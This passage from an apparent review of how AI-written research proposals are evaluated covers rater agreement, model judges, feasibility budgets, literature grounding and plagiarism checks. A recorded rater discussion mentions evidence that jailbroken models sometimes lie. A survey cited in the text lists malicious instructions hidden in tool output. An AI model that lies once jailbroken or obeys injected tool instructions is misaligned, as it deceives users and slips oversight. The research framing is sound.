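These anchors are more concrete than "good" or "excellent", at least for raters who have heard many fellows pitch projects. But they depend on each rater's idea of what a typical language model writes, which varies between people and goes out of date as models improve. Raters using them may also be tempted to mark down prose that sounds like a model's. The team recognized this risk and told raters to focus on the concepts.

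Raters gave no separate scores for feasibility, grounding, soundness or novelty. They were asked to imagine choosing projects for two fellows with four months and $15,000 a month each for computing, but they could accept a project that ran somewhat over time because someone could adjust it later. They were also asked not to penalise a poor choice of model or dataset, since the fellows could change it during the work, but to penalise a proposal that added nothing to a well-known public paper. So the overall score mostly reflects whether the idea is worth pursuing, and a proposal with fixable faults in its budget or data could still get a 5.

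For each question, raters also reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They could call two proposals equal or skip questions outside their expertise. Baig and colleagues wanted a few reliable preferences rather than many forced guesses.

### Scoring alone, then in pairs

Four of the ten raters scored the three proposals for each question. They first worked alone and had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on those questions before revising its scores.

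The team compared each rater's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair rather than with their partner's, because partners who have just talked tend to agree even if the conversation made both their judgments worse. The table shows the percentage of the time that a rater and someone from the other pair preferred the same proposal when comparing two proposals for the same question. Ties are excluded, and random guessing would give 50%.

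| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

The headline result is that agreement rose from 53% for all first-round judgments to 68% for strong-confidence judgments after discussion, or from a kappa of 0.06 to 0.36 when corrected for chance. Agreement over all judgments fell slightly after discussion, and only the confident judgments improved. Discussion may help raters mainly by showing them which of their opinions to trust.

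The 68% is also based on only 58 comparisons, which gives it a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the rise from 59% to 68% among confident judgments could be due to chance. One rater supplied 30 of the 58, and that rater's agreement on these was only about two points higher than on all of their first-round judgments. All seven raters who reported strong confidence after discussion improved, but four of them contributed four or fewer comparisons each.

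Averaging two raters' scores takes less effort than discussion, and in theory it should cancel some of the noise. Baig and colleagues took the strong-confidence judgments from before the discussion and averaged each rater's scores with the partner's. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging. They conclude that the conversation added information that the separate scores did not contain. This is plausible, because averaging keeps half of the error when one rater misreads a proposal, while in a discussion the partner can point it out. But the 57% is based on only 44 comparisons, so the advantage of discussion over averaging is not firmly established.

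Large differences in score give better evidence that discussion helps raters agree. When a confident rater put two proposals for the same question at least two points apart, the other pair agreed 46% of the time before discussion and 83% after it. For proposals written for different questions, the figures were 59% and 79%. The same-question figures come from only 26 comparisons before discussion and 18 after it. There are more comparisons across questions, but many of them involve the same few proposals.

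### How the team arrived at 77%

The benchmark consists of pairs for which one rater reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That rater's preference became the correct answer. This rule left 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared in 114 of them, so Baig and colleagues allowed each proposal to appear at most ten times, leaving 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

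To estimate how well another expert would do on these pairs of proposals, the team needed other people's preferences. For the 18 pairs written for the same question, they could use the other pair of raters, who had scored both proposals. The remaining 74 pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often nobody else had scored both. For these, the team randomly picked one of the two scores each proposal had received from its opposing pair of raters, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred.

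Suppose the first rater prefers proposal A to proposal B. Two other people gave A a 4 and a 2, and another two gave B a 3 and a 1. If we draw one score for each proposal, A scores higher in three of the four possible draws (4 against 3, 4 against 1, and 2 against 1) and lower in the fourth (2 against 3), so the estimated agreement for this pair is 75%. The estimate for the whole benchmark was 77%, after the team dropped seven pairs that produced only ties.

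This method mixes up real disagreement with differences in strictness. If a harsh rater scores A and a generous one scores B, A can lose even though both raters would have preferred it. Baig and colleagues therefore think that 77% is slightly too low. In their summary of the study, they report 83% agreement when they used only pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals. This avoids the problem because a strict rater is strict with both proposals. But only 50 of the 92 pairs have such a rater, and those 50 may be easier than the rest, so the six-point difference may not come entirely from the method.

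The 77% figure may also be too high. Agreement is only about 70% on the 52 pairs that remain when the four most frequent proposals are excluded. The team also justified its filters with the same ratings it used for the final estimate, which tends to inflate the result. Agreement was much lower on another 24 questions, for which the team generated proposals differently and used only four of the raters. It considered those data lower quality and left them out.

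Whatever its exact value, the agreement figure applies to the cases that experts find clear. The 135 proposals can form 9,045 pairs, and only 166 passed the filters for confidence and score gap. Many of the other pairs had no rater in common, but many had a rater who was unsure or saw little difference. Almost three quarters of overall scores were a 2 or a 3, so two proposals picked at random will rarely be two points apart. Someone choosing between two decent proposals for the same project should expect agreement closer to 53% than to 77%.

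The preferences also come from very few people. Three raters supplied 79 of the 92 answers, and one of them supplied 38. On 16 pairs, most comparisons by the opposing raters went against the official answer.

Low agreement between raters can make a comparison of proposal sources meaningless. In an earlier round without discussion or confidence ratings, Baig and colleagues compared their generated proposals with human ones and with proposals Opus 4.6 wrote without the elaborate procedure. The generated proposals won about half the time against each. Raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result would have been similar even if one source had been much better. The team attributes the result mostly to noise.

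They had also entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round for the fellowship in December 2025. The selectors did not know that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### Why the raters disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The shares are approximate because a model did the sorting. The last column is a judgment about what could reduce each kind of disagreement.

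| Main cause | Share | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Specialist raters, or an experiment |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A rubric with fixed weights or separate scores |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | More time, or discussion |
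| One rater did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search before rating |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer proposals |
| Uncertainty about how far a proposal answers the question | 5% | A clearer instruction |

A better rubric could directly address about a quarter of the disagreements, those over how to weight the criteria and how fully a proposal answers the question. Raters were already told to ignore how fully a proposal answers the question, so stating a rule does not guarantee that people follow it. Fixed weights also would not change anyone's mind about whether novelty matters more than tractability.

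In one recorded discussion, two raters compared projects on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One rater preferred a simple check for whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in the model, because it was a natural first step. The other found it unoriginal and preferred a project that built on evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After talking, the first rater gave both projects a 3 but still put the simple check slightly ahead, and the second rater did not change their view. Both had understood the proposals but disagreed because they wanted different things from a project.

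The largest category is harder to deal with. If two experts disagree about whether a technique will generalise, changing the wording of the form won't resolve it. Baig and colleagues recommend giving raters proposals from their own narrow specialities, which should help when one rater knows more than the other. When specialists disagree, someone has to run the experiment to find out who is right.

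### Model judges on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Each model read the raters' rubric and predicted which proposal a particular rater had preferred. The team showed every pair in both orders, with and without the motivating question, and averaged the answers. Chance is 50%. Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 59%. The lowest score was 41%.

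Fable 5 probably has some ability to predict these raters, though its top score of 60% is weak evidence on its own. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would reach 60% about one time in 26, and if 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one would reach it. But Fable 5 also improved with effort, from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned at length, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. When it was shown the motivating questions, it reached 69% on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions.

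The ranking of the models is less trustworthy. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty at about ten points either way for each model. Small changes in the instructions could also change a model's score. When the team asked models for their own judgment instead of asking them to predict a rater's, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

Some models were sensitive to the order of the two proposals. Swapping them changed the probability that the most sensitive model gave to a proposal by 25 percentage points on average, compared with about four for Fable 5. Part of this is ordinary variation, because models also give somewhat different answers when they see the same pair twice in the same order. The more order-sensitive models tended to be less accurate, even though the team had averaged over both orders.

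Models also gave too much weight to the motivating question. All the proposals answered their questions well enough, and the rubric told raters and models to judge the ideas themselves. But when both proposals in a pair were written for the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs. On these same-question pairs, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time with the question shown and 47% with it hidden, and hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points. Other raters agreed with the official answer on 82% of these pairs. There were only 18 of them, so the percentages are rough, but nearly every model did badly.

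Models' and raters' preferences also seem to depend on different qualities. The team asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated with their judgments of importance at between 0.56 and 0.83, but the raters' preferences correlated with those judgments at only 0.07 to 0.23. Raters tended to prefer the proposals that models picked as more novel and less tractable. The Stanford reviewers' overall scores were almost unrelated to feasibility. In TASTE, the raters' preference for less tractable proposals may partly reflect the rubric, which made allowances for projects that were too large.

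Newer models did not do better. Nine of the models that Baig and colleagues tested came out in June and July 2026, after Fable 5, and scored between 46% and 59%. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models each scored 48%.

### Ten minutes per proposal

After the team published the study, a reader objected that neither side had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. Raters had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The causes of disagreement partly support this objection. About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading, which more time would reduce, or from a rater not knowing about earlier work, which a search would turn up. But time is unlikely to be the whole problem, because the Stanford reviewers spent about three times as long on each idea and their agreement was still low.

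Another reader pointed out that the human raters had discussed their judgments and the models had not. Before discussion, the humans were also close to chance. The team replied that a capable model should benefit more from extra reasoning time than from a staged conversation, but accepted that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. The 77% is therefore a score for experts who had discussed the proposals, not for experts who had only read them.

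A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposals. The answers in TASTE record what experts preferred, and a model that disagrees with the experts could be right about which project would succeed. To check one pair, researchers would have to carry out both proposals, which at the rubric's budget would take 16 months of their time and up to $240,000 of computing.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided the problem by scoring research taste through results. A model received one of eight machine-learning research problems and designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The score depended on how much compute the model needed to match a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than any in the August study, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. This is compatible with the TASTE results, because Sherburn's models worked on a problem chosen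 for them and could learn from each experiment before designing the next, whereas a judge of proposals has to choose before there are any results.

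## Rating feasibility against a stated budget

Judging whether a proposal is feasible requires knowing who would carry it out, with what resources and by when. The TASTE raters had this information, but they could forgive a plan that overran. The 2024 Stanford form specified a typical PhD student with one to two months. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) instructs its model judges to consider one independent researcher with one to two weeks and either a local GPU or a modest budget for commercial models. A five-week project for one person fits the Stanford time limit but not the 2026 one, so an accurate rater would score its feasibility differently in the two studies.

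### The same budget for every system

*AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a written budget to both the systems that write proposals and the model that judges them. Of its 100 machine-learning tasks, 50 come from workshops' calls for papers, which describe a broad topic, and 50 come from survey articles, which list a field's open problems. One survey, on how language models use software tools, lists four such problems, including malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

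Each task file contains this background, the budget and a form with ten fields: title, question, hypothesis, method, experiments, baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), success criteria, related work, limitations and a resource plan. The budget is four A100 graphics processors (GPUs), 200 GPU hours, $200 of credit for commercial models, eight weeks, and 40 hours of human annotation. A GPU hour is one GPU running for an hour. Running all four at once would use up the 200 hours in about two days, so a plan can fit into eight weeks and still need too much computing time.

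The judge, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scores each proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve items. Four concern validity, including grounding and testability, and four concern novelty. The other four split feasibility into parts:

| Feasibility item | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Technical | The required methods exist, and the plan doesn't rely on information nobody could have |
| Data | The data and labels exist, and the team can get them |
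| Budget | The whole programme, including comparisons and repeat runs, fits the stated limits |
| Verification | The measurements, controls and sample could produce credible evidence |

Verification is a matter of soundness. The judge counts resource shortfalls only under the budget item. This avoids a problem with the 2024 scale, on which a 3 could mean either a flawed experiment or an expensive one.

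For each item, the judge works through a checklist before choosing a score. The budget checklist covers processor time, model fees, annotation costs, special equipment, and time for baselines and repeat runs. The judge can look up prices online, so it doesn't have to rely on the proposal's own calculations. A 5 means the plan needs clearly less than the budget, with ample room for extra runs. A 3 means only a scaled-down trial would fit, and a 1 means the plan clearly exceeds the budget and no meaningful test is possible.

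The overall score is the plain average of the twelve items, so a proposal can make up for an impossible budget with high marks elsewhere. One task was a call for papers on generative AI in biology. Virtual-Scientists, a system in which simulated researchers discuss ideas, proposed designing proteins around a set of changing shapes instead of one fixed shape. The judge found that the plan did not fit into 200 GPU hours and gave it 2 for budget. Its twelve scores still average 4.17, the same as another system's proposal that got 5 for budget, because it scored higher on novelty. A laboratory that picked proposals by overall score would miss this difference unless the lowest feasibility score was reported next to the average.

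### What the feasibility scores can support

Zhou and colleagues checked the judge against peer review only on novelty, using 600 papers submitted to three leading conferences. The reviewers had not scored the four kinds of novelty separately, so Gemini converted their comments into scores from 1 to 5. It then scored each paper again from the title and abstract alone. For the novelty of the problem and of the method, the two scores differed by at most one point on 94% to 97% of papers.

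Agreement within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale. Both sets of scores averaged about 3, and a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. The scores matched exactly on only 43% to 58% of papers. The same model produced both sets, so any misreading it makes consistently could raise the agreement.

Experts wrote the rules behind the feasibility scores, but nobody compared the judge's verdicts with an expert's or ran the experiments to see what they cost.

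Zhou and colleagues first compared eight published harnesses, programs that take a language model through steps such as searching, criticising and rewriting. All eight used Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their average budget scores ranged from 4.27 to 4.88, and most of the differences in overall score came from novelty. SciMON, which rewrites an idea until it differs enough from earlier papers, scored highest for novelty of method and lowest for budget. Its plans included sprawling sets of extra experiments.

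They then kept one harness, CoI-Agent, and changed the model inside it. The table gives averages over the 100 tasks.

| Model | Technical | Data | Budget | Verification | Overall (all 12 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.98 | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.98 | 4.91 | 4.93 | 5.00 | 4.13 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 4.76 | 4.89 | 4.81 | 4.97 | 4.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.20 | 4.98 | 3.93 |
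| Tencent HY3 | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.78 | 4.90 | 3.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 4.41 | 4.69 | 4.73 | 4.30 | 3.87 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.11 | 4.73 | 4.68 | 4.37 | 3.59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.93 | 3.57 | 2.80 | 1.70 | 1.84 |

Llama 4 Scout scored poorly on almost everything. The other seven models averaged above 4 on every feasibility item, so the scale hardly separates them. GPT-OSS-120B is a partial exception because its experiments would apparently give convincing evidence but often strain the budget. A single feasibility score would have hidden this difference.

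The high scores may be deserved, since staying within a limit is easier when the instructions state it and the form has a field for resources. But a lenient judge would also give high scores, and without human ratings there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, ranked the eight models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.83), with Llama 4 Scout again last. The two judges ranked different models first, each from the judge's own company. Two judges are too few to establish favouritism, but the top of the ranking is less certain than the bottom.

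### When the budget changes

A stated budget should also affect what a system proposes. Zhou and colleagues gave CoI-Agent three survey topics, each under three budgets:

| Budget | GPUs | GPU hours | Model credit | Weeks | Annotation hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 20 | $20 | 2 | 8 |
| Academic | 4 | 200 | $200 | 8 | 40 |
| Large laboratory | 8 | 2,000 | $2,000 | 16 | 80 |

For robot control, the student plan used only a simulated tabletop environment, while the large-laboratory plan added 240 trials on a real robot. For the inner workings of language models, the student plan analysed existing tools without training anything, and the larger budgets paid for work on progressively larger models. For the use of software tools, where experiments are cheap, the larger budgets paid for more tests of much the same kind, and the largest plan allocated only 740 of its 2,000 GPU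 hours.

All nine plans stayed within their GPU-hour limits, by their own estimates. But the budget doesn't mention a robot, so 240 real trials are feasible only for a laboratory that already has one.

Each combination of topic and budget also had only one plan. When Zhou and colleagues reran CoI-Agent on software tools with the academic budget, the new plan addressed a different problem from the first. Some of the differences between budgets could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

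### Six experts and thirty ratings

Human ratings of feasibility exist for some recent systems, but there are few of them. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts each rated five proposals on a scale from 0 to 5, without knowing which system had written them. Feasibility meant how realistic the plan was for a typical PhD-level researcher with one to two months. The experts were asked to consider resource constraints, but the definition gave no amounts of money, computing or equipment.

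Feasibility averaged 2.80, below novelty at 3.57 and impact at 3.47. A workflow in which the model repeatedly criticised its own draft scored lowest for feasibility, at 2.50. OpenAI's Deep Research, which splits a question into smaller ones, and a version of Google's Co-Scientist, in which simulated specialists debate, tied for the highest score, at 3.00.

Each of these averages comes from six ratings, so the gap between 2.50 and 3.00 is three points in total. If individual ratings typically differ from their average by about a point, chance alone could move the gap by roughly 1.1 points in either direction. The feasibility results therefore don't support any ranking of the workflows. The novelty gap between the self-criticism workflow and the best two was two points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

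The comparison between fields is even weaker. General AI proposals averaged 3.80 for feasibility and climate proposals averaged 2.20, but each average came from one expert. The climate expert may have been stricter or pictured a researcher with less equipment. It is also unclear how many ratings each proposal received. Saraogi and colleagues report six per proposal, but also say that each expert rated proposals from their own field, which would mean only one or two.

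The study found a weak positive correlation of 0.23 between novelty and feasibility, and concluded that creative plans need not be less practical. With 30 ratings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.55, and it should be wider because each expert supplied five of the ratings. The data are compatible with a modest trade-off, no relation, or novel plans being clearly more feasible.

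The experts' comments may be more useful than their average ratings. Some wrote that plans from the Gemini 3 Pro workflow needed a lot of computing power, and that climate and biotechnology plans lacked proper experimental protocols.

### Criteria taken from published papers

A general rubric can't cover what each project requires. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) therefore uses a separate rubric for each research goal, drawn from published papers. A language model read each paper and described up to three of its new ideas. For each idea, it wrote a research goal that the idea could meet, 15 criteria for judging a plan, and a reference solution based on the paper. A second model cut each list to ten criteria and kept the best set of goal, criteria and solution from each paper.

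One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Some of the criteria for this goal repeat its stated requirements, such as full automation. Others cover important requirements that the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for deciding when to stop revising the instructions.

A model grades the plan by checking the part relevant to each criterion against seven general guidelines. For example, that part must be specific, well justified and efficient in cost and effort. A criterion counts as met only if the model finds no violation, and the score is the share of criteria met. Goel and colleagues used these scores to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write better plans.

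They then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained versions for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes allotted for each comparison. The experts also rated the criteria and considered 84% of them at least likely to be necessary for a good plan.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time overall, but only 36% of the time on feasibility. They counted a plan as more feasible if it had fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity. Difficult steps were acceptable if the plan justified them and simpler alternatives were worse. A plan that used a thousand GPUs could therefore win if it needed all of them. The 36% shows that the trained plans were more complicated, but not whether a particular laboratory could carry them out.

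The complexity probably came from the training. A copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans, and its scores for cost efficiency rose as training went on. Cost-efficiency scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that Goel and colleagues used as a check, fell. Stronger models were not reliable judges of feasibility either. Three of them picked the same plan as the majority of experts 63% to 73% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.16 to 0.23.

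The expert study covered only machine learning. Goel and colleagues also trained on medical papers, but only language models judged those plans.

### Does one paper's checklist penalise good alternatives?

A paper describes one way of reaching a goal. If it compares its method with three others on a particular dataset, a checklist drawn from it may reward proposals for using that dataset and those comparisons, even though other choices would have worked as well. The checklist may also reflect the original team's budget, so a plan for one GPU could lose marks for leaving out an experiment that the team ran on fifty.

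Goel and colleagues tried to prevent this. They told the model that wrote the criteria to leave out minor details because several solutions could be valid, and told the grader that the reference solution was only one possible approach. The experts' ratings suggest that this mostly worked, but 16% of the criteria, or between one and two in a list of ten on average, scored 3 or lower. A 3 meant that a good plan might take another approach.

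*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026; a different Si from the Stanford studies) applied a stricter kind of checklist to plans written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study used 152 papers selected for talks at the 2026 ICLR conference. It turned each paper's choices into questions that a model judge answered with yes (1 point), partial (0.5) or no (0). Claude Code ran a model whose training data ended before the papers appeared.

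Even the best of the agent's ideas for each paper averaged 0.29. In a separate task, the agent received the paper's problem and method and planned only the experiments. These plans averaged 0.36. They scored 0.52 for the purpose of the experiments but 0.31 for the setup, which covers choices such as datasets and models. The agent often planned to test the paper's claim in a different way.

Some of the agent's methods may have been worse than the original ones. Si, Chu and colleagues observed that the agent tended to fall back on common models and standard measures where the human researchers had designed something for their particular question. But the scores measure only similarity to the original, so they can't show how often a different choice was a bad one. Human annotators checked the scoring on 20 examples, and they too rated only similarity, not whether the agent's plan would have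 worked.

A proposal can also score low because its description lacks detail. Goel and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet grade the reference solutions, which a model with access to the criteria had summarised from the source papers. The solutions met only 24% of the criteria, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the summaries omitting important details.

The objection is strong against checklists that reward resemblance and weaker against lists of necessary features that experts have reviewed. A direct test would be to give the same idea to a second group of human researchers and score their plan against the first group's checklist. If good human plans also scored about 0.36, the checklist would be measuring one team's preferences.

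Another remedy is to compare a proposal with many papers. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores a proposal by its closest match among the ten most similar papers published after a cutoff date, so an approach that differs from one paper can still match another. Experts compared 60 proposals from the paper's trained model with proposals derived from published papers, and each side won 25 times, with ten ties. The method still undervalues good ideas that nobody went on to publish. It also doesn't measure cost, because the closest match may come from a laboratory with far more resources.

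### One proposal under two rubrics

An expanded version of the invented quote-first answering proposal shows what a stated budget adds. The team will use three freely available models and 2,000 questions, 500 of them about hospital records. Each model will answer every question three times with the quoting step and three times without it, for a total of 36,000 answers. At 15 seconds of GPU time per answer, this will take 150 GPU hours. Two clinicians will each check 600 answers at four minutes per answer, which will take 80 hours in total. The hospital will take ten weeks to approve access to its data, and the work will take another four.

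The vague rubric is a scale from 1, "not feasible", to 5, "very feasible". One rater gives the proposal a 4 because it uses free models and needs no training. Another, who has waited for hospital data before, gives it a 2. Neither is mistaken, because they are picturing different teams. The proposer can't tell from the average of 3 what to change.

The budgeted checklist compares each requirement with a limit. The limits here are the three budgets from AlphaIdeaBench.

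| Requirement | Student | Academic | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 GPU hours | No (limit 20) | Yes (limit 200) | Yes (limit 2,000) |
| Data access after 10 weeks | No (limit 2) | No (limit 8) | Yes (limit 16) |
| Two annotators, 80 hours in total | No (limit 8) | No (limit 40) | Yes, with none to spare (limit 80) |
| 14 weeks in all | No (limit 2) | No (limit 8) | Yes (limit 16) |

For the academic team, the first rater was right about computing but missed the hospital's approval process and the clinicians' time. For the large laboratory, the second rater's 2 was too harsh. The checklist includes annotation hours but still doesn't state whose they are. Eighty hours of clinicians' time is much harder to get than eighty hours of students' time, so a good checklist would also specify the annotators' qualifications.

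The rater also has to estimate the compute for the experiment that the hypothesis requires, which may be larger than the planned one. This plan has no comparison with a prompt that only asks the model to answer carefully. Adding that comparison raises the total to 54,000 answers and 225 GPU hours, which is over the academic limit. Running each prompt twice instead of three times reduces the total to 150 GPU hours.

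The academic team could fix the other problems by replacing the hospital questions with public ones and having each annotator check 300 answers. The project would then take four weeks and 40 annotation hours. These changes work if the hypothesis is about long documents in general. If it is about hospital records, the team would need to secure access to the data before the eight weeks begin, because the public questions would not test the hypothesis.

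## Checking proposals against the existing literature

A proposal that fits its budget can still waste the money if another group has already run the experiment or if the earlier result it relies on does not exist. To catch these problems, raters must compare the proposal with existing papers, which few have time to do thoroughly.

Grounding covers three questions: whether the cited work exists and supports the claims it is cited for, whether the proposal repeats work that it does not cite, and whether it draws on the literature that people in the field rely on. A proposal can do well on one and badly on another.

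Suppose the proposal for quote-first answering cites a real paper in which quoting reduced errors. If that paper tested only single paragraphs, it isn't evidence about long documents, and the proposal misreports it. If another group has published the same method under the name "evidence-first prompting", the idea isn't new, even if every citation is accurate. If the proposal cites only papers on prompting, its author may have missed years of research on finding the right passage in a long text.

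### Whether the cited work supports the claim

The easiest check is whether the papers cited in a proposal exist. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that language models without a search tool invented 78% to 90% of the papers they cited. Newer proposal systems avoid most of this by letting the model cite only papers it has retrieved from a database.

Checking whether a real paper supports a statement takes more work. For example, a checker would first split the sentence "Quoting the source reduces wrong answers without slowing the model" into two claims, one about errors and one about speed. The checker then retrieves passages that bear on each claim, from the cited paper or from the wider literature, and a person or a model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it. If the paper reports errors but not speed,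 it can support only the first claim, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would hide that.

*ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar procedure to the methods a proposal plans to use. A model lists the methods and writes a search query for each. The system runs each query on an index of 285.6 million passages from research papers and downloads the papers that the matching passages refer to. The model discards the irrelevant papers, summarises the methods and results of the rest, and notes what supports the planned method, what contradicts it and how to improve it. A separate module compares the idea with the abstracts of related papers on one kind of contribution at a time, such as its data or its way of measuring results.

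Moussa and colleagues call the first module a soundness check, but it is closer to what this report calls grounding, because it looks at whether similar methods have worked before. For quote-first answering, it would search for studies in which quoting helped or failed. It would not check whether the proposal describes its own citations correctly.

To test ScholarEval, Moussa and colleagues reconstructed 117 research ideas from papers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology, leaving out the results. They split the original reviewers' comments on the ideas into 1,076 separate points, which six specialists corrected. One idea was to use brain scans to measure how widely people spread their attention, and a reviewer had objected that the experiment lacked a neutral condition for comparison. ScholarEval's reviews covered over 20% more of these points, in relative terms,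 than OpenAI's Deep Research did. In a separate study, 18 experts made 46 evaluations and rated ScholarEval higher for its use of literature, the validity of its feedback and its usefulness.

This is some of the little evidence from outside machine learning. But the team chose papers whose reviewers agreed, which probably made the criticisms easier to anticipate. All the ideas also came from papers written by humans. Coverage counts only the points that a review gets right, so a long review full of mistaken objections could still score well. The experts' ratings of validity therefore matter more than the 20% coverage.

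IdeaScientist, the proposal system from Liu and colleagues, builds some of the checking into the writing. Each claim about prior work must carry the database identifier of a paper, and a separate agent reads full papers and answers the writer's questions about them. Training rewards each proposal with a content score:

content score = g × (quality + similarity + citation overlap) / 3

Here g is 0 if the proposal fails basic checks, including one on its citations, and 1 otherwise. A model judge rates quality, which includes how well evidence supports the proposal. Similarity measures how closely the proposal's main decisions match those in a human paper on the same problem. Citation overlap is the F1 score for the two reference lists, which is twice the number of papers they share divided by their combined length. If the proposal cites 20 papers, the human paper cites 30, and they share 10,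 the overlap is 20/50, or 0.4.

An identifier helps a rater find a cited paper, but the paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Citation overlap can't detect this either, because it compares only the lists of cited papers. Liu and colleagues did not score citation accuracy when they evaluated the finished system, so their results show how good the proposals seemed to judges, but not how often the proposals' claims about earlier work were true.

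Two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, and Liu and colleagues conclude that model judges are a reasonable substitute. But averaging removes some noise, so a third expert who agreed with each of the two as closely as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.63, higher than any of the model judges. In blind comparisons on 50 problems, two annotators showed a statistically significant preference for the trained IdeaScientist over every rival system except DeepScientist. Its lead over its own untrained version was not significant.

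### When experts hunt for the source

A proposal can cite its sources correctly and still omit a paper that already contains its method. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that model-written research was plagiarised and to look for the source.

The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on twelve topics, which Gupta and Pruthi generated with the code from the 2024 Stanford study and the same Claude model. Each topic had five proposals, and an expert in that topic examined three of them. The other 14 documents were published showcases: four proposals from the Stanford team and ten complete papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. The experts used a scale of similarity to earlier work:

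| Score | Relation to earlier work | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method corresponds one-to-one with that of one or two papers | 9 |
| 4 | A significant part of the method combines two or three papers | 9 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the supposed source papers' authors for confirmation. These authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents, seven of which had a score of 5. Including another six cases, whose source authors could not be reached, would bring the total to 36%.

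Researchers whose work had allegedly been copied often disagreed with the experts, even though they might be expected to overstate the copying. The published counts imply that they responded to 18 accusations and lowered six of them to a score of 3 or less. If a third of the six unanswered accusations were also wrong, about 32% of the documents would contain copied work. With only 50 documents, sampling error puts the confirmed share between about 14% and 37%.

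One of the confirmed cases was a Stanford showcase proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which estimates how confident a language model is by comparing several of its answers. Its steps correspond one-to-one with those of a 2023 paper, but it uses different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The researchers who wrote the paper confirmed the match.

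The expert reviewers in the Stanford study, who were rating the ideas rather than looking for a source, had not noticed the overlap with an existing paper. New terminology makes the source hard to find with a keyword search, and hard to recognise even for someone who has read it. To find it, a reviewer would have to restate the proposal in the field's usual terms and compare the methods step by step, which few would do without a reason for suspicion.

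Asking experts to look for plagiarism can also lead them to find too much of it, as the lowered scores suggest. A bigger limitation is that the experts examined no human proposals. PhD students also reinvent existing methods, and nobody knows how many of the human ideas in the Stanford study would have passed the same check. The 24% figure is a good reason to check model-written proposals before running them, but it doesn't show that models copy more than people do. A matching method also doesn't show whether the model reproduced a paper from its training data or arrived at the method independently, though a laboratory that ran the proposal would waste its money either way.

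### Why automatic detectors missed the copies

To filter out existing ideas, the Stanford system had Claude compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers from a literature search. Every new proposal that the experts gave a 5 had passed this filter.

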